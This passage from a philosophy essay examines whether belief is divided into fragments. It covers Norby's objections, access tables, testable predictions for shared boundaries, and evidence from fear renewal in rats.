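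Norby's argument shows that fragments are not the large memory systems psychologists have identified, but not that there are no fragments. Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, hold that fragments are real parts of the mind's architecture, but they distinguish stores of information by patterns of access. They see no important difference between someone who has two stores but can open only one at a time and someone who has one store but can reach only half of it. They admit they have "absolutely no idea" how to find out which is the case. On their approach, there could well be a boundary in the middle of the woman's animal store. We need to know whether her memories become available in groups or one at a time, each by its own cue. If they become available one at a time, every fragment shrinks to a single belief and there is no point in talking about fragments.

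### When is a fragment active?

Norby then sets the psychology aside and lets fragmentationists treat fragments as a model. On this reading, two beliefs are in different fragments as long as they guide behaviour in different circumstances. Fragmentationists could then replace the classical view with what he calls the fragmented belief law: whenever the fragment that holds your belief that p is active, you are disposed to think and act as if p were true.

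The difficulty is with the word "active". According to Norby, a fragment is active when its beliefs guide behaviour, which includes the person being disposed to act as if they were true. Substituting this definition turns the law into the claim that if you believe that p, you are disposed to act as if p is true whenever you are disposed to act as if the beliefs in p's fragment are true. Since p is one of those beliefs, this couldn't be false of anyone. In Sam's case, it means that he will act as if Sally were unfaithful whenever he is disposed to act as if she were unfaithful.

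This is correct about the law, but a fragmentationist also has to say which beliefs are in which fragment. She can be wrong about that, as with Lewis's street and railway. If Magellan says that Apple Street runs north–south, but immediately tells people on it to turn off at a right angle to reach Banana Street, then his beliefs about the two compass directions don't share a fragment after all.

Whenever her account fails, she can save it by dividing the fragment again. Norby is right about anyone who allows this without limit. Egan shares the worry, as do Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo, who model a mind as a list of circumstances, each paired with the information available in it, and warn against making the circumstances too specific.

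In a footnote, Norby qualifies his claim about activation, granting that psychologists can say informative things about it because they try to discover which variables make a state or process active. It is a discovery that the letters "Sal" help people use what they know about Oregon, even if "active" means only "guiding behaviour". He also considers using "active" to refer to a psychological or neural process that comes before behaviour. He advises fragmentationists against this because knowledge can be active in this sense without affecting what a person goes on to do, which would make the fragmented belief law false.

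This concedes a lot, because a law that could be false is not trivial. If "active" refers to a process, Norby's complaint about emptiness no longer applies. The counterexamples he has in mind also seem manageable, since a fragmentationist could say that activation makes information available, or makes its use more likely, without guaranteeing its use. Bendaña and Mandelbaum suggest that fragments are organised around the places where people learned things, and that returning to such a place, or being reminded of it, tends to activate the fragment. We can check where someone is without waiting to see what he does, so the suggestion has content, even if it may be mistaken.

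### Do the conditions make the fragment unnecessary?

Norby answers that once we know the conditions, we don't need the fragments. Suppose psychologists discover exactly when Magellan relies on each of his beliefs. If we add their findings to the fragmented belief law, it will predict his behaviour, but the findings would have predicted it without the law. The chapter *Implicit Bias and the Fragmented Mind* contains a similar argument about people whose implicit biases conflict with their explicit attitudes. According to this argument, if beliefs are representations stored in the mind, then access to them, rather than fragmentation, explains the conflict.

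Whether we need fragments depends on what the psychologists find. Suppose Magellan has ten beliefs about his town. On any occasion, each belief either guides him or doesn't, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. If each belief has its own cues, and the cues turn up independently, we should see many of these combinations over time. If the beliefs are divided between two fragments, and exactly one fragment is active at a time, we should see only two.

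Finding only two would be remarkable. We could still write ten rules, one for each belief, but they wouldn't explain why the same two conditions kept recurring. We also couldn't use them to predict anything about an eleventh belief. If we thought there were fragments, we could find out which one the new belief was in and then predict when Magellan would use it. Real people's beliefs are unlikely to divide so neatly. Bendaña and Mandelbaum themselves suspect that the truth is somewhere between their account and the opposite extreme, on which all of a person's beliefs form a single web.

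The contrast between access and fragmentation is therefore less sharp than it seems. When Bendaña and Mandelbaum call a mind fragmented, they are already making a claim about access, namely that it comes in blocks. Someone who thinks that access explains everything still has to say whether it comes in blocks or item by item, and if they say blocks, they disagree with Bendaña and Mandelbaum about very little.

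Kimberly Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, a dissertation at the University of California, Los Angeles, replies to Norby. She agrees that fragmentationists have not explained how inconsistent beliefs guide behaviour, but she is not sure that the objection is fatal, because they could still supply an explanation. She notes that Christopher Cherniak, an early fragmentationist, proposed looking to the study of memory. That proposal alone doesn't answer Norby, who expects the study of memory to make fragments unnecessary, but it would if research showed that memories become available in blocks.

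Johnston also gives a reason why they might. People have different modes of reasoning, which she describes as collections of rules and habits that develop around a common kind of problem, such as finding one's way or deciding whether to believe what someone says. Each mode uses and produces its own beliefs, and there is some pressure to keep those beliefs consistent with one another. Someone who has failed several times to quit smoking, and has just resolved to try again, can conclude that she will smoke when she thinks about herself as an outside observer would, but that she won't when she thinks as the person who has to carry out the resolution.

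This adds something, because we can often tell what kind of problem someone is working on before we hear her answer. But it doesn't cover the standard example. Johnston discusses a man who, like Lewis, has one map for walking and another for the train. She doesn't think walking and taking the train differ enough to count as separate modes, so on her view he has simply made a mistake. It also isn't obvious that Sam changes modes when he stops reassuring his friends and starts questioning his wife.

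Johnston's main objection to fragmentation differs from Norby's. As she defines the view, nobody can use inconsistent fragments in the same episode of reasoning. She thinks people do this, and that the smoker is right to do it when deciding, for instance, whether to give away her cigarettes. If Johnston is right, fragmentation as she defines it is false but not trivial, because a view that ruled nothing out could not have a counterexample.

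### Belief and acceptance

A fragmentationist might give up on saying when people will act on their beliefs and claim only that someone who believes p will in some circumstances act as if p is true. Norby calls this the modest generalization and objects that it is true of states other than belief. One of these is acceptance, a notion he takes from Robert Stalnaker. We can accept something for a particular purpose without believing it, and even while knowing it is false.

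In the example Norby adapts from Stalnaker, someone complains that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. His listener knows that the tooth isn't gold, but she talks as if it were to keep the conversation moving. She therefore acts, in some circumstances, as if the tooth were gold, as the modest generalization requires of a believer, but she doesn't believe that it is.

The classical view correctly implies that the listener doesn't believe the tooth is gold, because someone who believed it would act accordingly in a wide range of circumstances. Norby admits that the classical view offers no account of Magellan, who has real beliefs but often fails to act on them. Fragmentationists can count Magellan as a believer because they require less for belief, but they then struggle to exclude the listener.

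This is a good argument against the modest generalization, but a fragmentationist could require an active fragment to guide a person's bets and inferences as well as what he says. Magellan and the listener differ in this way even during the conversation. She would refuse to buy the tooth at the price of gold, and if asked whether it was really gold, she would say no. Her knowledge that it isn't gold guides her the whole time. While Magellan is relying on his belief that Apple Street runs north–south, he would bet on it and tell anyone who asked that it really does.

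Egan can't accept this requirement as it stands. He describes Ron, another character adapted from Stalnaker, who plays expert chess in the common room while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games. Egan wants to explain Ron's moves by one belief state and his advice by another that Ron has at the same time. The state behind the advice doesn't guide Ron's moves, so the range of behaviour it guides may be quite narrow. It presumably counts as a belief because Ron is sincere. Norby allows that further conditions, such as one on how the state came about, might separate belief from acceptance. But he thinks they would still miss something, because belief and acceptance seem to differ in what they do.

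This problem is more serious for Sam than for Magellan. Suppose Sam tells his friends that Sally is faithful, but nothing else he does depends on it. He may then only be accepting that she is faithful, to spare himself an embarrassing conversation. If we credited him with a fragment on this evidence, we would be counting acceptance as belief, and he might not be deceived at all. Lynch's test is useful here, since a man who merely accepts that his wife is faithful would not risk his savings on it.

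### Empty or superfluous?

Norby argues both that the fragmentation hypothesis is empty and that it is superfluous. A hypothesis is empty if it commits us to nothing beyond the behaviour we wanted to explain. It is superfluous if it commits us to something more, but we can explain the evidence just as well without it. Norby makes the first charge when he says that the fragmented belief law is trivial. He makes the second when he says that we could make the same predictions from the activating conditions without fragments, and Mele makes this charge too, against the self-deceiver's second belief. To answer the first charge, a fragmentationist has to say what her hypothesis rules out, and to answer the second, she needs evidence that the simpler explanation can't account for.

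The charge of emptiness is most serious for those whom Aronowitz calls dispositionalists, among them Elga and Rayo. They hold that having fragments is just being disposed to act in a pattern best explained by more than one set of beliefs. On this view, each fragment is consistent by definition, so the consistency of people's fragments isn't a discovery. Representationalists, such as Bendaña and Mandelbaum, think that fragments are psychologically real. Aronowitz argues that triviality is no problem for them, because the number of fragments a person has is a fact about her that theorists don't get to choose.

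That seems too generous. If representationalists could detect fragments only by noticing inconsistent behaviour, they could still posit a new fragment for every inconsistency, and believing that the fragments were real wouldn't improve the explanation. Bendaña and Mandelbaum avoid this problem by proposing conditions of activation that we can check. Their account therefore has content, but it would be superfluous if single cues explained the same behaviour equally well.

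Norby also names Davidson as a target, but the argument about activation hardly affects Davidson's view. Davidson's claim that a wish causes and sustains a belief across a boundary could be false, so it isn't empty. His partition, like the more elaborate one that Pears proposed, can instead be criticised as unnecessary.

Michael Murez, in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, presents the choice as a dilemma for both fragments and mental files, which threaten to be "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". A mental file is a body of information about a single thing, under one way of thinking of it. Aronowitz's example is someone who thinks of Havel the politician and Havel the playwright without realising that they are the same man. Murez nevertheless defends a model of belief that includes both fragments and files.

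Norby's argument illustrates both dangers. If a fragment is whatever happens to be guiding behaviour, it explains very little. If fragments are supposed to be the known memory systems, the case of the woman with inconsistent beliefs about octopuses is evidence against that view. But a fragment could be larger than a single memory and smaller than a memory system, and Norby's argument doesn't rule out fragments of that size. A fragmentationist who wants to explain anything has to risk being refuted, because a claim that no evidence could count against wouldn't help us understand Sam.

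### Dormitive virtue

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, a power to put people to sleep. This is philosophers' stock example of an explanation that only renames what it is supposed to explain. In psychology, Bertram Gawronski (2022) argues against mentioning mental constructs in the definition of bias as a behavioural phenomenon, because this leads to circular explanations. Similarly, if we define Sam's fragments by his inconsistent behaviour, we can't use them to explain that behaviour.

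The candidate's answer still has some value. Suppose that patients have only ever taken opium at bedtime, in a dark room, from a soothing nurse. Someone who says that opium has the power to cause sleep is denying that their sleep is due entirely to the darkness or the nurse. He implies that opium would also make people drowsy at noon, and he gives chemists a reason to study the drug. Early in the nineteenth century, they isolated morphine from it. Naming a disposition can therefore be a useful first step if it helps us look for the cause and predict new cases, but it stops being useful when people treat the name as the explanation and stop looking.

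The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives conditions for fragmented belief that allow it to be a first step of this kind. In some contexts the best explanation of what a person does must involve her taking p to be true, in others it must involve her not taking p to be true, and a change of belief must not explain the difference. Schwarz is right that these conditions are not trivial. A man who learns about the affair on Tuesday and stops defending his wife on Wednesday doesn't meet them. Neither does Sam, if Mele can explain everything Sam does by a single belief and a suspicion.

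But even meeting Schwarz's conditions would only show that there is something to explain. We would know that Sam's information was available in some situations and not in others, but we would still have to find out why, as the chemists did with opium. In Sam's case, unlike Magellan's, the explanation would also have to involve a wish.

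## What must a fragmentation account add before it predicts anything?

We can't predict what someone will do from a list of their fragments alone. Egan shows this by imagining a counterpart of Lewis who has the same two maps of Princeton but uses them the other way round. On the train he uses the map on which Nassau Street and the railway run east–west, and on Nassau Street he uses the one on which they run north–south. The two men have the same fragments, but if we asked them on the same train which way was north, they would point in different directions. To predict their answers, we also need to know when each man uses which map.

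Egan therefore suggests describing a mind as a set of pairs, each made up of a belief state and the behaviour it guides. He leaves open how to specify that behaviour, but mentions questions, tasks, places and incoming stimuli among the candidates. He calls limiting this choice an urgent problem for fragmentationists.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, begin with phone books. An ordinary phone book and one sorted by number contain the same listings, but only the second is much use to a hacker who has a number and wants its owner's name. Information in memory can also be easier to retrieve from one cue than from another. Jack's neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he answers at once that she is the person in 23-H, but he can't say who lives in 23-H when asked.

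An access table pairs each access condition with the information available in it. Elga and Rayo give one for an eyewitness to a crime. At line-ups she confidently picks out men with thin, bearded faces, but when she works with a police artist, she confidently produces a sketch of a fat, beardless face.

| Access condition | Information available |
|---|---|
| Recognising the culprit by sight | He had a thin, bearded face |
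| Producing a sketch of the culprit | He had a fat, beardless face |

Simpler descriptions of her don't work as well as the table. If we say she is unsure about the beard, we should expect her to hesitate, and she doesn't. The table also distinguishes her from a second witness, who picks beardless men at line-ups and sketches bearded ones. If we say only that she believes both that he had a beard and that he didn't, our description fits both witnesses equally well.

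A critic might reply that Jack has no belief about who lives in 23-H until a question prompts one. Elga and Rayo then ask what about Jack makes the right answer come so easily to one question and not to the other. If the critic says that he has a memory that only some questions bring back, she has to say which ones, and so she is writing an access table herself. This reply succeeds, but it also shows that using an access table commits us to little. A table could also describe Norby's cue-dependent retrieval, in which each memory has its own cues. A mind has fragments in a more interesting sense only if many rows of its table share a few bodies of information.

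Elga and Rayo's later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021), puts probabilities in each row of the table. Their rule is that a person in a given condition should choose the act with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities in the row for that condition. Someone with a perfectly unified mind has a table with only one row, so for her this is the ordinary rule of maximizing expected utility.

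Putting probabilities in the rows lets us distinguish a divided Sam from a merely suspicious one. Suppose he puts the chance of an affair at 0.1 when he is with friends and at 0.7 when he is waiting for Sally to come home. As before, an act loses him C if she is faithful and gains him G if she isn't. With his friends, he should act only if G is more than nine times C. At home, he should act if G is more than about 0.43 times C. If he were merely suspicious, with the same probability in both places, he would require the same ratio of G to C in both.

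This test assumes that Sam cares equally about the outcomes in both places. Elga and Rayo allow that a person's values might also differ from row to row, and Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo, “Fragmentation and Logical Omniscience”*, points out that this gives a theorist even more ways to match whatever someone does. The earlier rule is equivalent to saying that Sam should act when s/(1 − s) × G/C > 1, where s is the chance he gives to an affair. If he takes a risk at home that he would refuse among friends, he may think an affair more likely when he is at home, or he may mind it more there, and his beliefs are divided only in the first case.

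### Two ways to limit the rows

Suppose the eyewitness attends twenty line-ups and picks a beardless man at the fourth. We could give that line-up its own row, in which the available information is that the culprit had no beard. Our table would then fit all twenty choices, but the new row would not help us predict the twenty-first. If we kept adding rows like this, we would end up with a list of everything she did, and the word "information" would add nothing to it. Egan warns against this, as do Elga and Rayo. Egan adds that there ought to be some pattern of behaviour that it would be wrong to explain by a person's beliefs.

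We could prevent this by requiring, as Bendaña and Mandelbaum do, that the rows match real divisions in the mind. We could then add a row for the fourth line-up only if we had evidence for it besides her choice there. But we would first have to discover the divisions.

The other way, which Elga and Rayo take, is to rely on general standards for interpreting people, whatever their minds are like inside. They compare an access table to the degrees of confidence in decision theory, which theorists assign to people without saying how the brain records them. They also borrow Rohit Parikh's comparison to a book buyer who wants fast delivery and doesn't care whether the seller keeps the book in a warehouse or prints it to order. One advantage is that we can credit two creatures with the same information even if their brains are entirely different. Elga and Rayo ask for conditions fine enough to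 capture as many of a person's rational dispositions as possible, but coarse enough to keep the description "reasonably systematic". By this standard, we should probably leave out the fourth line-up and call her choice a slip.

It is hard to say how many choices a row must capture to be worth adding. J. Robert G. Williams offers a stricter standard. According to *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* (2021), which discusses his work, Williams ties belief to a distinct and repeatable inner state, whose content is whatever the most rationalizing interpretation of the person assigns to it.

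A fragment that appeared at only one line-up would fail this standard because it would not be repeatable. But a requirement about inner states is partly a requirement about architecture, so the two approaches may be less separate than they look.

Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, doubts that we can leave out architecture. People may fail to use information because they have stored it badly, or because converting it into the form they need is too hard. Such failures may follow no simple pattern at the level of beliefs. To find out whether they do, we have to try to predict behaviour. A theorist can take either approach without trying this. She can match her rows to parts of the brain after seeing what someone did, or write a tidy summary of last month's behaviour that doesn't fit this month's.

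### What a shared boundary rules out

Suppose we observe Sam in ten situations and record in each whether he acts as if Sally were faithful. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible records. If we credit him with one fragment according to which she is faithful and another according to which she isn't, and decide only afterwards which one guided him in each situation, we can match every possible record. This version of the account therefore rules out nothing, and Norby's charge of emptiness is correct against it.

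Now suppose we record five things in each situation: whether Sam acts as if Sally is faithful, as if she is at the office when she is late, as if Jones is only a friend, as if the report about the theatre was a mistake, and as if the marriage will last. Across ten situations that makes 50 yes-or-no entries, so there are 2⁵⁰ possible records, about 1.1 quadrillion. If we can divide the ten situations differently for each proposition, we can still match every possible record.

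But suppose the same division has to apply to all five propositions. There are 2¹⁰ ways to divide the situations between two fragments. Each fragment contains five yes-or-no answers, so there are 2⁵ × 2⁵, or 2¹⁰, ways to fill the two fragments. That allows at most 2²⁰ records, about a million. Some combinations produce the same record, so the exact number is 506,944. Two fragments with a shared division therefore rule out all but about one in two billion of the possible records.

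This also answers Norby's claim that we no longer need fragments once we know the conditions in which people rely on their beliefs. We have to observe all 50 entries if every belief has its own conditions, but if the beliefs share a boundary, we can observe some entries and predict the rest. Suppose Sam's two fragments disagree about whether Sally is faithful. Ten observations of how he acts on that question show us which situations fall on each side of the boundary. For each of the other four propositions, we then need only one observation on each side. From these 18 observations, we can predict the remaining 32 entries. The chance of getting all 32 right by tossing a coin for each is about one in four billion.

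Sam's five propositions bear on one another. If he became convinced for an hour that Sally was unfaithful, he would infer that she wasn't at the office and that Jones wasn't only a friend. A single wavering belief and ordinary reasoning could therefore produce a shared boundary. The case would be a better test if it included something he couldn't infer. Suppose the friend who told him about Jones also mentioned, that same evening, that the theatre was closing for repairs. If Sam could remember the repairs only in situations where he also distrusted Sally, a shared body of information would explain this, whereas inference wouldn't.

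### Conditions fixed in advance

In the example, we still chose the boundary after seeing how Sam behaved. If we had said beforehand that one fragment would guide him in the five situations with friends and the other in the five at home, only 1,024 of the 2⁵⁰ records would have been possible. So a fragmentation account should first of all fix its access conditions in advance. To do that, we must be able to recognise a condition without looking at the behaviour we want to explain.

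Being on a train clearly meets this requirement, but other conditions are less straightforward. Elga and Rayo describe a puzzle solver who can't think of an English word ending in "mt", although she knows how to spell "dreamt". In their table, the information is available to her when the word is salient and unavailable when it isn't. We can check this condition if we make the word salient by mentioning it, but we are reasoning in a circle if we conclude that it must have been salient because she solved the puzzle.

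Pillin (2026), in *Fragmented Justification*, distinguishes fragments by a person's circumstances, including her perspective, focus, practical goals and the information accessible to her. We can often find out someone's goals in advance, but accessible information is what an access table is supposed to predict, so using it to distinguish fragments would make the prediction circular. This isn't a problem for Pillin's theory, which is about what people are justified in believing, but it is for a theory that predicts behaviour. Hoek (2022), in *Questions in Action*, makes the more promising proposal that the beliefs guiding a choice depend systematically on the question the choice poses. Kipper (2024), in *Idle Questions*, objects that Hoek links belief to action too rigidly, but a rigid link is easier to test.

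An account with fixed conditions is wrong if the person's behaviour changes while the condition stays the same, or stays the same when the condition changes. If Sam defends Sally to his friends on Monday and denounces her to the same friends on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between, being with friends is not the condition that matters. Adding a condition for Tuesdays to save the account would abandon the requirement that its conditions be fixed.

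### Failures of integration

The second requirement, according to Egan, is that a model specify what kinds of evidence each fragment responds to. He argues that new evidence cannot reach every fragment equally. If it did, the fragments would grow more alike until nothing divided them, and it would be a mystery how they had become separate in the first place. In one version of his power-cut example, the man going upstairs to check his email has updated his beliefs about the television but not about the computer.

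An integration failure occurs when new information changes one fragment but not another to which it is also relevant. One such failure proves little, because everyone misses some consequences of what they learn. The failures must occur where the proposed boundary predicts them. Suppose Sam hears over dinner with friends that Jones moved abroad a month ago. If there is a boundary between his evenings with friends and his evenings at home, he should readily use this news for the rest of the dinner, perhaps to dismiss a rumour about last week. At home, he should still suspect that Sally is out with Jones.

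If he immediately stops suspecting Jones at home as well, the boundary isn't there. The account also fails if he overlooks the news as often at dinner as he does at home, because then he is just bad at using what he hears. So we have to compare how well information spreads within a fragment with how well it spreads between fragments.

### Boundaries that last

The third requirement is that the boundary be stable, dividing the same bodies of information across many topics and over time. Jack's condition, having to supply a name when given an apartment number, applies to all his neighbours. If he can usually recall their apartment numbers from their names but not their names from their apartment numbers, we have learned something general about his memory. If he has this trouble only with Beatrice Ogden, it concerns a single memory, which we should not call a fragment.

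A stable boundary can eventually disappear, as it did when Lewis's two maps of Princeton became one. But an account that allows such mergers must specify what causes them, such as someone asking about the street and the railway in the same conversation. We should reject the boundary if each new topic requires a different one, or if it fails a month later when nothing has happened that would remove it.

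This requirement also limits what fragments can explain. Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, objects that if we explained every calculation as the joining of two fragments, we would have to put nearly every mathematical belief in its own fragment. He is right, and defenders of fragmentation should agree, because failing to work out a sum is not enough reason to draw a boundary between fragments.

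### Playing well and advising badly

Most of the conditions so far have been circumstances, such as riding on a train or having dinner with friends. Ron, the chess player who gives his classmates terrible advice while playing expertly himself, shows that circumstances aren't enough. He does both in the same room at the same time, so however precisely we describe his circumstances, we can't use them to separate his moves from his advice. Egan concludes that we need to specify which kinds of behaviour a belief state guides, as well as when it guides them. Stalnaker had already allowed that a person could have two stable belief states at once, each displayed in a different kind of action.

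Egan thinks that a rich system of sound beliefs best explains how well Ron plays chess, but one might object that he has a skill and no special beliefs about the game. The integration requirement suggests a way to check. Suppose we tell Ron mid-game that his opponent never notices threats from knights. If he starts using his knights more, his play responds to new information much as beliefs do. But if he still advises the classmate who will play her next to leave the knights on their starting squares, he has failed to integrate what we told him.

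Elga and Rayo describe a real case in which only the type of action differs. A patient known as D.F. had visual agnosia, a disorder in which people can see but can't recognise what they are looking at. She could neither describe nor demonstrate the angle of a slot, but when she reached out to post a card through it, she matched the angle without error. She also couldn't report the width of a block, but as she reached for it, she opened her finger and thumb to the right size. The boundary between reporting and reaching therefore held for both angles and widths, which is the sort of stability a fragmentation account needs. It is less clear that she had beliefs about the slot, since she seemed completely unaware of what was guiding her hand.

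Healthy people show something similar. To turn a bicycle right, one typically starts by steering left. Every competent cyclist does this, but few can explain it, and most will say they start by steering right.

Theorists have more freedom if access conditions can include kinds of behaviour. Suppose we record three kinds in each of Sam's ten situations: what he says, what he does and what he would bet. That gives 30 combinations of situation and behaviour, or 150 entries for five propositions. If all five propositions share a boundary, the account allows at most 2³⁰ × 2¹⁰, or 2⁴⁰, of the 2¹⁵⁰ possible records. It therefore still rules out nearly all of them, as long as we name the kinds of behaviour beforehand.

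Sam might praise Sally to their dinner guests while keeping an eye on her phone. A boundary between dinners and evenings alone would put both behaviors on the same side, so he may well need one between his words and his actions. But unless his bets or private plans sometimes agreed with his words, he might not believe that Sally is faithful and might only be accepting it in order to get through dinner.

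### How much hangs together inside a fragment?

In Elga and Rayo's model, the probabilities in each row obey the usual laws, so someone who is certain of several facts in one row is also certain of everything that follows from them. Critics say this strong prediction is false. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* adapts an objection from Bjerring and Tang (2023). Suppose a person can see that one formula entails a second and that the second entails a third. If both facts are available to her in the same row, her confidence in the first formula can't exceed her confidence in the second, which can't exceed her confidence in the third, so her probabilities respect the entailment from the first to the third. But real people often see both entailments and still miss that the first formula entails the third.

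The paper makes the same objection about Lewis. The fragment that guided him on Nassau Street implies that the railway doesn't run north–south, but if he had never worked this out, he might not have agreed to it in any situation. The paper proposes that the mind takes time to combine pieces of information and may run out of time or attention before it finishes. It claims that such limits can explain every case of limited access without appealing to fragments.

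A single store of beliefs and limited time to search it could also explain why Lewis pointed in different directions. His belief about the street was the quickest guide to north on Nassau Street, and his belief about the railway was the quickest on the train. Asking him on the train which way Nassau Street ran could have separated the two explanations, but nobody seems to have done so. If he had a single store, he would probably have retrieved his belief about the street directly and said east–west. If a separate fragment was guiding him on the train, he would have said north–south, or at least had trouble saying east–west.

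The objection does show that the fragmentation hypothesis makes false predictions, and so is not empty, if each fragment must contain all its own consequences. This gives fragmentationists a reason to weaken that requirement. The predictions about Sam's 50 entries did not require him to draw any conclusions, only that his beliefs become available and unavailable together, which could be true of someone who reasons slowly. But slow reasoning would still need its own explanation. Schwarz observes that people can typically put together two or three relevant facts but not seven or eight, and he knows of no fragmentation model that accounts for this.

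### Beating a unified model

Even an account that meets all three requirements may be no better than a simpler one. A unified mind is an access table with a single row, so a fragmented model can always fit the behaviour we used to build it at least as well as a unified model can. A close fit is therefore no evidence for fragments. We should build both models from some of a person's behaviour and see which better predicts the rest.

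Suppose we build a table for the eyewitness from her first few line-ups and sketches and then hold ten more of each. The fragmented model predicts that she will pick bearded men at all ten line-ups and draw none in the ten sketches. A unified model on which she has one definite belief about the beard predicts the same kind of face throughout. If she continues as before, the fragmented model will be right 20 times and the unified model 10 times. If she now chooses beards about half the time in both tasks, each model will be right about 10 times, and the second row of the table will not have improved our predictions.

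We could make the test harder by adding a feature that neither model has covered, such as a scar. If she picks a scarred man at one line-up and leaves the scar out of one sketch, the fragmented model predicts that she will keep picking scarred men at line-ups and leaving the scar out of sketches. This checks whether the boundary that separates her beliefs about the beard also separates her beliefs about the scar.

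The unified model that fragmentation is compared with has to be realistic. Pillin summarises an orthodox picture on which all of a person's beliefs form a single web, which adjusts to stay consistent whenever one belief changes. No real person is like that, so a fragmentation account could too easily do better. A fair competitor would let people be unsure, forget things, change their minds, reason slowly, and find some questions easier than others. It would treat Sam like Mele's husband, who has one false belief and some doubt about it.

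If the two models predict equally well, we should prefer the unified one. Schwarz goes further in his earlier post and treats fragmentation as a last resort. If a man says he is a vegetarian while eating a steak, we should first ask whether he meant what he said, or whether he has an unusual idea of what a vegetarian is. That is good advice about a single odd remark, but we should still prefer fragments when they predict new behaviour better, even if we could invent a unified explanation for each thing the person did. For Sam, this would mean working out his boundary from one month of his life and using it to predict what he will say, do and risk in the next month more accurately than we could by supposing he has a steady suspicion.

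## Do human memory and belief revision bear the predictions out?

Bendaña and Mandelbaum have made the most determined attempt to show that fragments are real parts of the human mind. Their opponent is the single web of belief, which they define as one store without duplicates, in which people resist a change more strongly the more adjustments it would require. They replace it with five theses:

1. Isolation: people keep information in separate structures, the fragments, and can reach each one independently.
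2. Inconsistency: if one fragment contains both p and not-p, the mind starts to remove the conflict, but it need not do so if p is in one fragment and not-p is in another.
3. Locality: people normally revise one fragment at a time.
4. Redundancy: several fragments may contain copies of the same belief.
5. Multiple resistance: people find it hardest to give up the beliefs that have the most copies.

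They derive three predictions from these theses, each opposed to a prediction of the web.

| | Single web | Fragments |
|---|---|---|
| New information that contradicts an old belief | Removes the old belief | Often leaves the old belief in place |
| A change of setting that is irrelevant to the task | Makes no difference to recall or reasoning | Can produce a different answer to the same question |
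| The beliefs people resist revising most | Logic and mathematics | Beliefs about themselves |

The web-of-belief model is too easy to refute, so a finding supports fragmentation only if a single store with ordinary doubt, forgetting and cue-dependent retrieval can't explain it equally well.

### Fear that returns

A rat that hears a tone just before each of several electric shocks soon freezes whenever it hears the tone. If experimenters then play the tone many times without a shock, the rat gradually stops freezing, which psychologists call extinction. But if the shocks took place in one chamber and extinction in another, the rat freezes at the tone again when it goes back to the first chamber, an effect called renewal.

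Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the rat stores the link between tone and shock in a fragment for the first chamber. That fragment is inactive during extinction, so it stays unchanged, and a return to the first chamber reactivates it. They report that renewal has occurred after as many as 160 extinction trials.

Tamai and Nakajima (2000), in *Renewal of Formerly Conditioned Fear in Rats after Extensive Extinction Training*, measured fear in 72 rats by how much a tone reduced their licking at a water spout. The rats lost their fear within 32 extinction trials, and some then had 40 or 80 more. When they returned to the first chamber, their fear was as strong after 112 trials as after 32. Longer extinction may still weaken renewal, as Denniston, Chang and Miller found in an experiment with up to 800 trials.

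Renewal also occurs in people. *Correlations between psychological tests and physiological responses during fear conditioning and renewal* reports that subjects' bodily responses to a threatening signal faded to baseline within five trials in the extinction setting, but rose sharply in the setting where they had learned the threat. Mele's objection that a skin response isn't a belief applies here too. But Bustamante, Uengoer and Lachnit (2016), in *Reminder Cues Modulate the Renewal Effect in Human Predictive Learning*, treat renewal as the persistence of expectations despite contrary evidence, and expectations are much closer to beliefs.

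The fragmentation explanation has a serious problem, however. If the fragment about the shocks is inactive in the second chamber, the rat shouldn't fear the tone there to begin with. Yet in *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*, Charles, Moriarty and colleagues found that rats did freeze at the tone in the second chamber, though less with each session.

Charles and colleagues also found that fear returns in places where a rat has never had a shock. They tested 32 rats in the first chamber and another 32 in a familiar but neutral third chamber. At the first tone, 30 of the 32 rats in the first chamber froze more than they did in the extinction chamber, and so did 29 of the 32 in the third. Averaged over five tones, the numbers were 27 and 21.

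The rats' fear seems to have been general, with only what they learned during extinction tied to a place. On this rival view, extinction adds a second, inhibitory memory that the tone is harmless, and the extinction chamber brings that memory to mind. Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow that the mind copies important information into fragments that aren't tied to a place, and they could reply that this happened here. But if such a copy made the rats freeze in the second chamber, it was active during extinction, and by the locality thesis extinction should have revised it.

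An even simpler rival explanation treats the chamber as one more cue. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, the shock an animal expects is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, and each strength changes when that sum is wrong. Suppose the tone starts extinction with a strength of 1 and the second chamber with 0. If both fall by the same amount, they end at 0.5 and −0.5. Their sum in that chamber is then zero, but in a neutral chamber the tone still has a strength of 0.5, so fear returns. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* develops later versions of this idea.

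If the extinction chamber had a strength of −0.5, it should also reduce the rats' fear of other sounds. Charles and colleagues tested this by pairing a click with shocks elsewhere and then playing it in both the first chamber and the extinction chamber. The rats froze about equally in both. The extinction chamber had therefore not become safe in general, and seems to have signalled only that the tone was harmless there. This result counts against the simple cue model, but is consistent with both fragments and a second memory that depends on the setting.

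Neither of these explains all the results. Some of Tamai and Nakajima's rats received the shocks and the extinction trials in the same chamber. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's account, extinction should have revised the only fragment about the tone, leaving no fear to return elsewhere. But fear did return in a different chamber after 72 extinction trials. It did not return after 112, which counts against the theory that leaving the extinction setting is enough to bring the fear back. *Comparing ABA, AAB, and ABC Renewal of Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioned Responding* used alcohol and sucrose instead of shocks, and found that returning to the original setting reliably revived the response, but merely leaving the extinction setting did not.

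### When only time has passed

An extinguished response can also return after a delay, without any change of place. Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain this effect, called spontaneous recovery, by treating a later time as a different context. Psychologists often use "context" this broadly. In *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues count emotions, drugs, recent trials and the passage of time as contexts.

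An experimenter can fix a delay in advance, so this explanation need not be circular. But some time passes before any change of mind, so if any interval can activate a different fragment, we can explain every change this way afterwards. Defenders of the account need to specify which fragment a delay will activate and how long the delay must be.

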